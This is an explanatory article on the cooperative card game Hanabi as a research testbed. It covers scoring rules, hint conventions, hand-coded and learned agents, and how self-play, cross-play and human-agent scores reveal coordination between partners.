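# What team scores in Hanabi show about people and artificial agents playing together

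## The game of Hanabi and the ways to pair its players

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who can see everyone's cards except their own. The players build stacks of cards, share a single score, and learn about their own hands mainly through a limited supply of hints. Antoine Bauza designed the game, which won the Spiel des Jahres, a board-game award, in 2013. The first research on programs that play it appeared in 2015, and researchers have since paired such programs with copies of themselves, with other programs and with people. A program that does well in one of these pairings often does badly in another, so a team's score is an uncertain guide to how well the partners understood each other. Most of the programs are small ones built only for Hanabi between 2015 and 2022, and their results don't show the limits of what AI systems can do in 2026.

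An agent is a program that plays Hanabi. A hand-coded agent follows rules that a person wrote, while a learned agent gets its strategy from training. The training is usually reinforcement learning, in which a neural network plays a very large number of games and shifts towards the choices that led to higher scores.

### The two-player game

The deck holds 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. Each of the two players holds five cards, facing away from their owner. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, so a perfect game scores 25 points, one for each card in the stacks.

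Under the rules that Bauza set out in *Hanabi*, a player must take one of three actions on each turn and may not pass.

- **Hint.** The player names one colour or one rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches. At least one card has to match. The hint costs one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- **Discard.** The player puts a card face up on the discard pile, which recovers a token. A player cannot discard while the team has all eight.
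- **Play.** The player puts a card on the table. If it is the next card for its colour, it joins the stack, and a 5 that completes a stack also recovers a token. If it fits nowhere, the play is a misplay: the card goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives.

After discarding or playing a card, the player draws a new one without looking at it. The game ends when the team loses its third life, when it completes all five stacks, or when the deck runs out and each player has taken one last turn.

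Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculated in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: the eight it starts with, up to 17 that it recovers by discarding, and four from completed stacks. That is too few to tell the players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need. Discarding to recover hints can also lower the team's best possible score. If a team discards both 2s of a colour, for example, it can never play that colour's 2, 3, 4 or 5, so its best possible score drops by four.

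Researchers score a game that ends on the third misplay in one of two ways. Strict scoring gives it 0, in line with the published rules, under which the players lose. Partial scoring still counts the cards on the stacks. Bard and colleagues use strict scoring. Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba (2017) used partial scoring in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi* to make their results comparable with earlier work. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) used it in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* because they thought it fairer to partners who have never met.

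A Hanabi score is hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule, because the choice of rule can change a conclusion. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, scored the same games under both rules. Their 2,040 recorded games between a person and a hand-coded agent averaged 7.2 points under strict scoring and 12.1 under partial scoring. The 4,900 games they simulated between hand-coded agents averaged 10.7 and 11.7. The teams with a person were therefore 3.5 points behind under strict scoring and 0.4 points ahead under partial scoring, a margin too small to distinguish from zero. Strict scoring lowered their average more because a third misplay ended 57.4% of their games, compared with 26.0% of the games between agents. The two sets of games involved different agents, so the figures are a poor comparison of people with programs.

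### Why Hanabi became a test of cooperation

In most of the games where computers first beat strong players, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, one side's gain is the other's loss. A program can prepare for such a game alone, because an equilibrium strategy (one of a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone) guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. Bard and colleagues point out that Hanabi offers no such guarantee, because how well a strategy works depends on what the partner does. Some equilibria in Hanabi are plainly bad. If both players give uninformative hints and ignore the hints they receive, neither can improve the team's result by changing strategy alone.

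Players share the payoff, so none has a motive to deceive, and conflicting interests cannot explain a poor result. They may not talk about the cards except through hints, each of which uses up a turn and a token. Every signal in Hanabi is also a move in the game, whereas many experiments on communication between artificial agents give them a separate channel where messages use up no turns or resources.

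Players make up for the shortage by asking why their partner acted. Suppose that nobody has played a red card yet and one player tells the other only that a card is red. It could be any red card from 1 to 5. But the hint used a token, and there would be little reason to use one on a red 4 that nobody can play for many turns, so the receiver concludes that the card is the red 1 and plays it. Even beginners reason like this in their first game, according to Bard and colleagues, who offer this as an observation about how people play and concede that it is hard to quantify.

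Hanabi was also practical to study. Bard and colleagues released a free simulator that takes about a tenth of a millisecond per turn, so a researcher can run thousands of games with little computing power. People also play Hanabi on public websites, and researchers later used records of those games as data.

### Literal information and conventions

The example of the red 1 rests on the distinction between literal information and what a partner may read into a hint. Literal information is everything that follows from the hints and the visible cards, with no inference about why the partner acted. It includes what a hint rules out, so a player who learns that two cards are red also learns that the other three are not. It also includes what a player can work out by counting, so a player who can see both blue 3s knows that none of their own cards is a blue 3. *What and Where in Identifying and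 Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) stresses that an exact calculation has to consider the whole hand at once, because the cards in a hand constrain one another.

Fukushima and colleagues give an example in which hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to a rank between 2 and 5. The red stack stands at 1 and the blue stack at 3, so the card is playable only if it is the red 2 or the blue 4. After the player rules out every copy they can see, eight candidates remain: one each of the red 2, red 3, red 4, red 5, blue 2 and blue 5, and two copies of the blue 4. Three of these are playable, so the play has a 37.5% chance of success based on literal information.

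Someone who keeps playing cards at such odds and seldom fails must be relying on something else. One candidate is a convention, a shared rule for reading more into an action than its literal meaning. Eger and colleagues mention that expert players often agree to play the leftmost of two or more equivalent cards. They add that no such agreement is universal, so their own agent assumes that the human partner chooses arbitrarily. A hand-coded agent's conventions can be read in its rules, but nobody wrote down those of a learned agent. Bard and colleagues caution that calling them conventions is a convenient shorthand for regularities in what the agent does.

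### Legibility and predictability

Two more terms, legibility and predictability, come from research on robots that work beside people. Motion is legible if someone watching can quickly and confidently infer its goal. It is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) separated these properties, which earlier work had tended to treat as one, in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) developed the distinction in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, using the example of a robot hand reaching for one of two objects.

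Inferring a goal from a motion is the reverse of predicting a motion from a goal, and a motion that makes one easier can make the other harder. A hand reaching for a green object would be expected to move straight towards it, but if a red object is close by, an observer cannot tell early on which one the hand will grasp. A path that bends away from the red object reveals the goal sooner but looks odder. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) measures both properties. Legibility at a given moment is the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal after seeing the motion so far. Predictability is the average log-likelihood per step of the completed motion, given that goal.

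Bayes' rule, which Dragan and Srinivasa use to model the observer, explains how an action can be surprising and clear at once:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose an observer thinks two goals are equally likely, and a certain movement has a 5% chance under the true goal and a 0.1% chance under the other. The movement is unlikely under either goal, but seeing it should make the observer about 98% sure of the true goal, because the ratio of the two chances is what matters.

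Legibility and predictability are ideas about continuous motion, applied here by analogy to a turn-based game. In Hanabi, the goal corresponds to what the partner is supposed to do with the cards. A hint is legible if the receiver can tell which card the hinter wants played, saved or discarded. An agent is predictable if a partner who knows the situation and the agent's aim can foresee what it will do. If an agent discards its oldest card whenever the rules allow, a partner who knows this habit can foresee every discard but learns nothing from them about which card to play. Conversely, a hint about a single card may have an obvious purpose even though it surprises a partner who expected a discard. No Hanabi score measures either property directly.

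### One table for every pairing

J(A,B) is the mean score of a team of A and B over many shuffles of the deck, with each moving first equally often. Hu and colleagues use nearly the same notation for the expected result of a pair of strategies. A′ is an agent trained by the same method as A but in a separate run, B is an agent trained by some other method, and H is a person. The kinds of score in the research literature then fit in one table, with a cell for each pairing.

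| | A | A′ | B | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | self-play | cross-play, same method | cross-play, other methods | human-agent |
| **A′** | | self-play | cross-play, other methods | human-agent |
| **B** | | | self-play | human-agent |
| **H** | | | | human pairs |

A self-play score, J(A,A), is what an agent scores when paired with a copy of itself, and it appears on the diagonal. A cross-play score is what it scores with an agent that it was not built or trained to play with. Hu and colleagues use "cross-play" only for agents from the same method. They treat these scores as an easy first test, because agents that cannot play with agents from another run of the same training are unlikely to play well with agents trained by others, let alone with people.

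A high cross-play score proves less than a low one. Bard and colleagues found that one of their two main training methods led to nearly the same strategy in every run. Agents trained this way would probably score well with one another without being any easier for a stranger to follow, so it matters whether a cross-play score comes from one method or several.

The column for H needs more care than the others because H stands for people rather than a fixed program. People differ in skill and change as they get used to a partner, so any value of J(A,H) is specific to a group of players and the amount of practice they have had.

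### A toy example

The following toy example explores how much we can infer about the rest of the table from its diagonal. The hand is legal in Hanabi, but the agents are invented, and they assume that whenever a hint touches two cards, exactly one of those cards is playable.

The blue stack stands at 1 and the other stacks are empty. The receiver holds, from oldest to newest, a red 4, a red 1 and a blue 1, along with a green 3 and a white 4. Only the red 1 is playable. The hinter can name red, which touches the red 4 and the red 1, or the rank 1, which touches the red 1 and the blue 1. The receiver cannot tell from the literal information in either hint which of the two cards to play.

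An agent called Newest always plays the newer of two touched cards, and it chooses its own hints to suit a partner who does the same. It names red, its copy plays the red 1, and the play succeeds. An agent called Oldest plays the older card. It names the rank 1, and its copy plays the red 1 as well. Now mix them. Newest names red and Oldest plays the red 4, a misplay. With the roles swapped, Oldest names the rank 1 and Newest plays the blue 1, which is also a misplay. A third agent, Guesser, tosses a coin both to choose a hint and to choose between touched cards, and it succeeds half the time with any partner. Counting 1 for a success and 0 for a misplay, the table is:

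| | Newest | Oldest | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newest** | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| **Oldest** | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| **Guesser** | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Newest and Oldest both have perfect self-play scores, yet they fail every time they play together. Suppose a second programmer, working independently, happens to write another agent with Newest's rule. That agent also scores 1 in self-play, and it scores 1 with the original Newest. Two agents with perfect self-play scores can therefore get either the worst possible score together or the best, so their self-play scores do not narrow the range at all. Newest also does better with Guesser, which reads nothing into a hint, than with Oldest, which consistently misreads it. In a full game, three such misreadings would end play and, under strict scoring, reduce the team's score to zero.

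Trained agents do diverge in this way. Bard and colleagues found that some agents from separate runs of one method used rank hints to mark different positions in the partner's hand as playable. One agent used colour hints to signal that the partner's fourth card could probably be discarded, while another used them to show which card to play.

The cells off the diagonal are also ambiguous. Imagine an agent that follows the newest-card rule when the number of hint tokens left is even and the oldest-card rule when it is odd. Both players can see the tokens, so the agent scores 1 with its copy. If even and odd counts are equally common, it scores ½ with Newest. Guesser gets the same score with Newest, even though it never shares a convention with Newest and this agent does in half of all positions. High scores are open to doubt too, because a patient pair can collect points from literal information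 alone, by playing only cards that the hints have shown to be safe. For any pairing in Hanabi, we therefore need to ask when a team score shows that one partner understood the other.

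## How hand-coded agents give and interpret hints

A hand-coded agent's rules determine whether it infers anything from a hint beyond the literal information. Most of these agents run through much the same routine each turn: play a safe card, discard a useless one, give a hint, or discard another card. They differ in how they choose hints and how they respond to the hints they receive. The designs range from those that can play with any partner who follows the rules of the game to those that need a partner who has learned the same code for hints.

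### Hints as plain facts

One of the earliest agents is Outer State, or Outer for short. Osawa's *Estimation of Own State by Opponent's Behavior in Cooperative Game Hanabi* (2015) lists five rules for it, and on each turn the agent follows the first that applies.

1. Play a card that is certain to be playable.
2. Discard a card that is certain to be useless.
3. If the partner holds a playable card, name that card's colour or its rank.
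4. If not, pick at random a card that the partner lacks information about, and name its colour or its rank.
5. If there are no hint tokens left, discard a card at random.

A player can know that a card is playable without knowing exactly which card it is. While all five stacks are empty, for example, any 1 is playable, whatever its colour. Outer plays a card only when that card is certain to be playable, so it never misplays.

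Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents*, rebuilt Outer and a simpler agent of Osawa's called Internal. Internal keeps no record of what its partner has been told, so it may repeat a hint, while Outer keeps one and always tells its partner something new. Outer stores nothing else about its partner, and none of its rules concerns what the partner will do after a hint. Giving random hints under rule 4 makes sense for such an agent, because every new hint rules something out, and extra information cannot lead a partner that waits for certainty into a mistake.

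Not all programs called Outer are identical, which matters when comparing results. The version in *Emergence of Cooperative Impression With Self-Estimation, Thinking Time, and Concordance of Risk*, a later study from Osawa's laboratory, also points out useless cards and sometimes names a card's rank before its colour.

Walton-Rivers and colleagues added several agents of their own. They based one, Cautious, on how people play, and it too never loses a life. Their IGGI agent is the same as Cautious except that, when it has nothing better to do, it discards its oldest card instead of a random one. They point out that this makes IGGI much easier to predict.

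Another of their agents, Piers, follows IGGI's rules but also takes some calculated risks. If it has more than one life left, it plays the card most likely to succeed, provided the chance is at least 60%. Once the deck is empty, it drops that threshold because there is little left to lose. When the team has fewer than four hint tokens and Piers has no useful card to point out, it tells its partner about a card that is safe to discard. Piers calculates its chances from the literal information, without considering what its partner meant by a hint.

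### Hints as invitations

A person may infer more from a hint than any of these agents encodes in it. Eger and colleagues give the example of a player who holds four red cards, none of them playable. A hint about red narrows down four cards at once, which helps a partner like Outer. A person, however, is likely to wonder why the hint came now, consider things like the order in which the cards arrived, and conclude that one of the four is playable.

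Eger and colleagues designed their Intentional agent around this habit, drawing on the work of the philosopher H. P. Grice. His *Logic and Conversation* (1975) describes four maxims that people follow in conversation. The maxim of relation asks speakers to be relevant, and the maxim of manner asks them to avoid obscurity and ambiguity. For Hanabi, Eger and colleagues took relation to mean that a hint should concern cards the receiver can act on now. They took manner to mean that a hint about certain cards is a message about those cards, not an indirect way to get the receiver to play a different one.

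Intentional keeps Outer's overall routine but chooses its hints differently. It starts with a table for every card in both hands, with a cell for each of the 25 combinations of colour and rank. Each cell holds the number of copies that the card's owner cannot yet account for. If a hint shows that a card is red, every cell outside the red column drops to zero. When the owner sees a copy of the red 1, the red 1 cell drops by one. Intentional's tables for its partner's cards are bound to be incomplete, because the partner can see Intentional's hand and Intentional cannot.

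The agent then goes through four steps.

1. It assigns an intention to each of the partner's cards. The intention is "play" if the card is playable now and "discard" if the card has become useless. It is "may discard" if the team still needs the card but another copy remains, and "keep" in all other cases.
2. For each legal hint, it updates the partner's tables as if it had given the hint, and predicts a reaction card by card. It expects the partner to keep any card that the hint does not touch. It expects the partner to play a touched card if at least one of the card's remaining identities is playable. Failing that, it predicts a discard if at least one identity is expendable, and otherwise that the partner will keep the card.
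3. It rejects the hint if the partner would play a card that is not meant for playing, or discard one that the partner should play or keep. It also rejects any hint that adds nothing new.
4. It scores the hints that remain, with 3 points for each card it expects the partner to play, 2 for each useless card it expects the partner to discard, and 1 for each expendable one. The hint with the highest total wins.

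If no hint scores above zero, Intentional discards the card that it estimates would lose the team the fewest points. Calculating this exactly would mean checking every possible order of the remaining deck, so the agent uses rules of thumb. It values cards the team will need soon above those needed later, and irreplaceable cards above those with a spare copy. A hint token counts as half a point.

### One position, eight hints

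Suppose the red stack is at 1, and the other stacks and the discard pile are empty. The partner holds, from left to right, a red 2, a blue 1, a green 4, a red 4 and a white 3, and has received no hints about them. Intentional's goal is for the partner to play the red 2 and the blue 1. It labels the other three cards "may discard" because each has a second copy still in the game.

Eight hints are legal. The last column of the table counts how many identities each hint rules out across the whole hand, assuming the partner could rule out none beforehand. A hint reduces the possible identities of a touched card from 25 to 5, and of an untouched card from 25 to 20. Intentional does not use this count in its calculation.

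| Hint | Cards touched | Predicted reaction | Score | Identities ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | red 2, red 4 | play either | rejected | 55 |
| Blue | blue 1 | play | 3 | 40 |
| Green | green 4 | play | rejected | 40 |
| White | white 3 | play | rejected | 40 |
| 1 | blue 1 | play | 3 | 40 |
| 2 | red 2 | play | 3 | 40 |
| 3 | white 3 | discard | 1 | 40 |
| 4 | green 4, red 4 | discard either | 2 | 55 |

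"Red" fails because, to the partner, either touched card could be the red 2, and playing the red 4 would lose a life. "Green" and "white" also fail because the partner might mistake the green 4 or the white 3 for a playable 1. Three hints tie for the highest score, 3 points. The program tries colours before ranks and replaces its current choice only when it finds a higher score, so it chooses "blue".

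A rule that maximised information would choose differently. The Van den Bergh agent, one of those Walton-Rivers and colleagues tested, uses such a rule when it has no useful or useless card to point out. The hints that rule out the most identities here are "red" and "4", but "red" could lead to a misplay and "4" identifies cards that nobody can play for many turns. Bard and colleagues make the same point with an example where one player holds four blue cards and another holds a single 1. A hint about the blue cards reveals more, but early in the game a hint about the 1 helps the team more because the player holding it can play it at once.

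Whether "red" is a bad hint depends on the partner. Outer might well choose it, since it gives information about the playable red 2. If the partner were also Outer, the hint would do no harm, because the receiver would hold both red cards until it was sure one was playable.

"Blue", "1" and "2" tie because of a weakness in the prediction step, which counts a single playable identity as enough, however unlikely it is. If the hinter's own hand contains no cards that affect the odds, the literal chance that the touched card is playable after "blue" is 30%, because three of the ten blue cards are 1s. After "2", the chance is 20%, because only the two red cards among the ten 2s would be playable. After "1", it is 86%, because 12 of the 14 remaining 1s would start a new stack. A partner who treats every hint as an invitation to play will play the right card in all three cases. Piers, with its 60%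 threshold, would play only after "1", and a cautious person might do the same. Intentional picks "blue" only because of the order in which it checks the options.

Points also add up across the hand, so a hint that invites the partner to discard any of four expendable cards would score 4 and beat a hint that gets a card played, even though the partner can discard only one card per turn. Such hands are rare, but they show that the scores are a rough ranking and not an estimate of how many points a hint will earn.

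### Asking why the partner gave a hint

Intentional chooses hints on the assumption that its partner will treat them as invitations to play a card, but it doesn't treat the hints it receives that way. It updates its tables and plays only if it is certain the card is playable, as Outer does. Two copies of Intentional therefore tend to get stuck, because each gives hints that leave the other too uncertain to play.

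Eger and colleagues' third agent, Full, interprets hints with the same logic it uses to give them. It can run the prediction step on its own hand, which it can't see, because that step uses only the table for each card and the list of cards the hint touched. Full then prefers playing a card to discarding one, and discarding to keeping. If several cards qualify, it takes the leftmost.

In the position above, Full in the partner's seat would play the blue 1 after hearing "blue", although the literal information gives the card a 30% chance of being playable. After hearing "red", it would play the leftmost red card, which is the red 2. If the two red cards were swapped, it would play the red 4 and lose a life. Full therefore assumes more about its partner than Intentional does, because it relies on the partner both to give hints as invitations to play and to read them that way. A partner like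 Outer, which sometimes names a card at random, will mislead it. Eger and colleagues give this as one reason why Outer and Full score badly together.

Osawa's Self-Recognition agent also looks for the reason behind a hint, but it makes the more specific assumption that its partner thinks exactly as it does. *Solving hanabi* (Osawa, 2015) compares the player's situation to blind man's bluff and links it to the way people adjust what they cannot observe about themselves by watching how others react. The agent follows Outer's rules until its partner has no playable card to hint at, and then does the following:

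1. It lists every hand that it could be holding, given the literal information.
2. It goes back to the position before its partner's last move and, for each of these hands, simulates what its own rules would have done in the partner's place.
3. It crosses out every hand for which the simulated move differs from the real one.
4. For each of its cards, it compares the two identities that appear most often in the hands that remain. If the leading identity appears more than 2.5 times as often as the runner-up, the agent treats the card as identified and acts on it.

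Osawa chose 2.5 because it gave the highest scores in trial runs. In his example, no stack has been started and the partner says that the agent's rightmost card is green. Outer's rules make that hint much more likely for a green 1 than for any other green card, so the agent concludes that the card is a green 1 and plays it.

A rough calculation shows why, assuming that Outer's random choices are all evenly weighted and that the agent has had no earlier hints. If the green card is a 1 and no other card in the hand is playable, Outer names its colour rather than its rank half the time. If the card is a green 3 and nothing in the hand is playable, Outer must pick it from five cards and then choose colour over rank, which happens one time in ten. If the hand contains a green 3 and a playable card, Outer hints at the playable card instead. The hint is therefore at least five times as likely with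 the green 1 as with the green 3. The deck also has three green 1s and only two green 3s, which further favours the 1.

Unlike Full, this method extracts information from the hints that a partner could have given but didn't. But five unknown cards can have up to 25⁵, or nearly 10 million, combinations of identities, and Eger and colleagues judged that going through them all would take too long with a person waiting for the next move.

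The inference also depends on how accurately the agent simulates its partner. *Emergence of Cooperative Impression* acknowledges that the 2015 work avoided this problem by having both players use the same algorithm. When the laboratory later tested the method with people, it analyzed only games in which the simulation was probably accurate.

### Partners that keep the same records

Arthur O'Dwyer, a programmer, wrote a family of Hanabi agents that build on one another. HolmesBot points out playable cards, warns its partner about valuable ones, draws inferences, and risks spare lives on uncertain plays. SmartBot also distinguishes between what a player knows and what the partner can tell that the player knows.

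SmartBot gives priority to playing cards that it knows are safe but that its partner thinks it may be unsure about, which saves the team a hint. For example, a hint may have shown SmartBot that one of its cards is a 1 when the red stack stands at 1 and the other four are empty. A second red 1 is in the discard pile, and the third is in the partner's hand. SmartBot can see all three red 1s, so it knows that its own 1 is another colour and is safe to play. The partner cannot see the red 1 in their own hand, so they think SmartBot may still be in doubt and might use a token on another hint.

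SmartBot works this out from a record of all public knowledge, including what earlier moves imply. Bard and colleagues explain that the record is reliable only if every player uses SmartBot's rules. With a different partner, SmartBot can form false beliefs, or even rule out every possible identity for a card because each one conflicts with how it assumes its partner plays. Outer can't make this mistake because it infers nothing from its partner's choices.

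FireFlower, another hand-coded agent that Bard and colleagues tested, follows a set of human-style conventions. It assigns probabilities to its partner's possible responses and picks the action with the best expected result, whereas Intentional predicts only one reaction for each card.

### A code agreed in advance

A newcomer might guess the conventions described so far. O'Dwyer's *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018) says that people find it natural to treat a hint about a specific card as a request to play it now. It contrasts this with methods based on logic puzzles in which people must work out the colour of their own hat from what others say about the hats they can see.

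In his simplest example, four players agree on a convention that lets the hinter tell the other three, with one hint, whether their leftmost cards are playable. The hinter counts how many of those three cards are playable and gives a colour hint if the number is even or a rank hint if it is odd. Suppose that Alice sees a red 4, a yellow 3 and a green 2 in the leftmost positions of Bob, Carol and Dan, and that only the yellow 3 and the green 2 are playable. Two is even, so she gives a colour hint, and it does not matter which colour or to whom. Bob sees two playable cards, which is already an even number, so he concludes that his own card is not playable. Carol sees only Dan's playable card, so hers must also be playable to make the total even. Dan reasons in the same way about his.

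*How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (Cox, De Silva and colleagues, 2015) extended the idea to five players with four cards each. In its recommendation strategy, a fixed list of priorities assigns each hand a number from 0 to 7. The numbers 0 to 3 mean "play" the first, second, third or fourth card, and 4 to 7 mean "discard" one of them. The hinter adds up the numbers for the other four hands and takes the remainder after dividing by 8. Each of the eight possible remainders has its own signal, because the hinter can give either a rank hint or a colour hint to any of four players.

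In one example, the four hands have the values 0, 4, 0 and 2. The total is 6, and the signal for 6 is a colour hint to the third player on the hinter's left. The player whose hand is worth 4 can see the other three hands, which add up to 2. This player subtracts 2 from 6 to get 4, which means they should discard their first card. The other three players work out their own recommendations from the same hint.

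Their information strategy uses the same arithmetic to identify cards instead of recommending moves. It selects the card in each hand that is most likely to be playable and divides that card's possible identities into up to eight numbered groups. If a card has 16 possible identities and three are useless, those three form one group, six others get a group each, and the last seven share a group. Each player learns from the hint which group their card belongs to, and a second hint about the same card identifies it if the team still needs it. With five players, this strategy averaged 24.68 points in simulation.

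A person who doesn't know the code wouldn't understand these hints. The cards a hint touches may have nothing to do with its message, so someone who reads it as Grice's maxims suggest may play a card that the hinter never meant to recommend. In terms of the earlier distinction, the hint is legible only to observers who know the code.

Researchers disagree about whether people could use such a code. Cox and colleagues thought players could manage the recommendation strategy with a little practice. Bard and colleagues agree that people could learn it, but they don't find it intuitive, and they consider the information strategy impractical because it requires so much record-keeping. O'Dwyer doubts that even his four-player example is practical for people. Two players also have less reason to try, because a hint can't inform several people at once.

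## Simulated games between agents

In a simulation, every pair of agents can play the same thousands of shuffled decks, so the luck of the deal has very little effect on the differences between the pairs' scores. Eger and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each pairing of Outer, Intentional and Full, using the same 10,000 shuffles for every pairing. The table shows the mean scores under partial scoring, with standard deviations in brackets.

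| | Outer | Intentional | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outer** | 12.8 (2.0) | 13.0 (2.1) | 6.9 (4.3) |
| **Intentional** | | 12.6 (2.6) | 14.6 (2.7) |
| **Full** | | | 17.1 (2.5) |

With this many games, the standard error of each mean is below 0.05 points, so even the 0.2-point difference in mean score between a pair of Outers and a pair of Intentionals is unlikely to be due to chance.

### How hints and readings meet

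Two Outer agents never misread each other, because they both treat hints as plain facts about the cards. But Outer usually needs both the colour and the rank of a card before it can be certain, so the team runs short of hints.

Two Intentionals do slightly worse, and a small example shows how they stall. Suppose the red stack is at 1 and the others are empty. The partner holds a blue 1, a useless red 1 and no other blue cards. Intentional hints "blue" and predicts that the partner will play the card. But the partner, also an Intentional, waits because a blue card could have any rank. The hint "1" would identify the blue 1 as playable, but it would also mark the red 1, which the partner might play as if it were a green, white or yellow 1. Intentional rejects that hint as dangerous and a second "blue" as uninformative, so the blue 1 stays in the partner's hand.

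Outer would say "1", because it is programmed to name whatever it has not yet named about a playable card. This is roughly how Eger and colleagues explain the 13.0 for Outer with Intentional, the best of the three scores without Full. Intentional gets enough facts from Outer to play its own cards, even though Outer doesn't understand what Intentional means by its hints.

Full and Intentional give hints in the same way, but only Full looks for the intention behind the hints it receives, so comparing their scores shows the effect of interpreting hints this way. In a team of two Intentionals, replacing one with Full raises the mean score from 12.6 to 14.6, and replacing the other as well raises it to 17.1. When the partner is Outer, whose hints have no such intention behind them, replacing Intentional with Full lowers the mean from 13.0 to 6.9.

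Full can misinterpret Outer's random hints. If Outer says "white" about a white 3 while the white stack is empty, Full treats the card as a white 1, plays it and loses a life. Eger and colleagues add that Full's hints also often fail to give Outer the certainty it needs to play or discard. Scores in these games varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.3, about twice that of two Outers.

Outer and Intentional never misplay, so the three pairings without Full would have the same average scores under strict scoring. The averages for the three pairings with Full would either stay the same or fall.

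The score of 12.8 for two Outers is also specific to one version of the program. Osawa reported 14.53 for his original, and Walton-Rivers and colleagues got 13.83 from their reconstruction. The public code for the 2017 experiment may explain the difference. According to Fukushima and colleagues, its agents use only hints to decide that a card is known, without ruling out the copies they can see, although the 2017 paper describes agents that do count visible cards. An agent that ignores visible cards needs more hints before it acts. Fukushima and colleagues did not check whether the experiment ran this version of the code.

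### Seven partners, two to five players

Testing only three agents by the same team is narrow. Walton-Rivers and colleagues tested eleven agents with seven kinds of partner: IGGI, Internal, Outer, Piers, Van den Bergh, an agent that makes random legal moves, and a deliberately bad one called Flawed. Flawed gives hints at random and plays any card with at least a 25% chance of success. In games with more than two players, all the partners were of the same kind, such as four IGGIs. Each agent played 11,200 games, two for each combination of 200 shuffles, four team sizes and seven partners.

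| Agent | All games | With Flawed | Two players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piers | 11.18 | 3.24 | 11.91 | 10.26 |
| IGGI | 10.96 | 3.26 | 11.76 | 10.09 |
| Van den Bergh | 10.88 | 3.23 | 10.55 | 10.29 |
| Search with partner model | 10.74 | 4.82 | 8.36 | 11.02 |
| Outer | 10.20 | 2.96 | 10.55 | 9.62 |
| Search without model | 5.90 | 1.80 | 4.80 | 7.14 |
| Flawed | 5.02 | 1.59 | 3.52 | 6.45 |
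| Random | 4.59 | 1.65 | 1.68 | 6.53 |

The two search agents matter most for the question of whether one player can anticipate another. Both guess at the hidden cards, simulate many continuations of the game and choose the move with the best results. The plain version allows for any legal move by its partner. The other runs a copy of its partner's program to choose the partner's move in each simulated position. The copy starts from a different random seed, so the search agent can simulate its partner's strategy but can't predict its random choices.

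Having a model of its partner raises the search agent's mean score from 5.90 to 10.74. Walton-Rivers and colleagues explain that the model removes branches that would never occur in a real game, and removes more when the partner's choices are less random. A predictable partner therefore helps a player a good deal if the player can use the predictions. However, the search agent was given its model, while a person has to build one by watching. Walton-Rivers and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest learning the model from play.

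The model helped most, relative to the other agents, when the partner was Flawed. A player who knows that Flawed will gamble can give it the information it needs to avoid bad gambles. But foreseeing a bad partner's moves doesn't make up for them, since the team still averaged only 4.82 points.

Team size complicates the overall ranking because the agent under test makes a smaller share of the moves in larger teams. The random player averages 1.68 points with one partner and 6.53 with four, because those four are copies of a better player. A five-player average therefore depends more on the partners and less on the agent than a two-player average does. Among the stronger agents, only the search agent with a model gets its lowest score in two-player games. Walton-Rivers and colleagues blame the random moves it uses for its own turns when it simulates the rest of a game, since these make up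 half of all moves in a two-player game and tend to end it quickly.

The other complication is that the pool contained several of the agents under test. One in seven of Piers's games was with a copy of itself, whereas the search agents never played with copies of themselves. According to a figure published later, two copies of Piers average 17.3 points in a two-player game. Excluding the games Piers played with its copies would lower its two-player mean from 11.9 to about 11.0.

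### The 2018 competition

A designer who knows an agent's partners in advance can tune the agent to them. *The 2018 Hanabi competition*, by Walton-Rivers, Williams and Bartle, describes a contest that made this harder. Its mixed track paired each entrant with seven strategies that the organisers kept secret, over 250 shuffles and all four team sizes, for 7,000 games. Entrants could test their agents on a website, but against different partners. The program restarted every agent before each game, so none could carry over what it had learned about a partner. A separate mirror track paired each agent with copies of itself for 1,000 games. Both tracks used partial scoring and allowed 40 milliseconds per move.

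The entrants prepared for unfamiliar partners in different ways. NYUGameLab used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to find a good fixed order for a list of rules. A variant of the MonteCarloNN agent tried to work out during the game which of the published strategies its partner was following. It could identify a partner only if the partner played like one of those strategies, and the organisers had said that the pool would include new agents as well as published ones.

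*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) reports that the winner, Goodman's tree search agent with hand-coded rules, scored 20.6 in self-play and 13.3 in cross-play. A gap of that size was normal even among agents designed to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

### When imitations play in place of the originals

Agents from different research groups usually can't play each other because their programs represent the game differently. For the Hanabi Open Agent Dataset (*HOAD*), Sarmasi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) solved this by recording 500,000 games by each of eight agents, replaying them in a common simulator and training one neural network to imitate each agent. They then ran 500 two-player games for every pairing of the networks.

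The results form two clusters. Imitations of O'Dwyer's HolmesBot and two simpler relatives, Simplebot and Valuebot, average between 11.2 and 18.3 points when they play with one another. Imitations of Outer, IGGI, Piers and Van den Bergh generally score lower, from 1.0 to 11.8 in mixed pairs. Most pairs drawn from different clusters average below 2, and Simplebot and Outer average 0.0 together in either seating order. Sarmasi and colleagues conclude that agents need similar strategies to avoid miscommunication. They attribute the clusters to shared code, since each group of hand-coded agents came from a single codebase.

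The original agents probably would not fail so badly. Simplebot and Outer each play a card only when they know it is playable, so the original programs would not lose a life together and would be unlikely to score zero in all 500 games. The failure more likely comes from the networks trained to imitate them. The network for Outer chose the same action as the original only 66.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for Simplebot. HolmesBot's imitation scored 14.7 with its own copy, six points less than the original. A network trained on one agent's games also has little basis for choosing an action when an unfamiliar partner leads it into positions that never occurred in those games.

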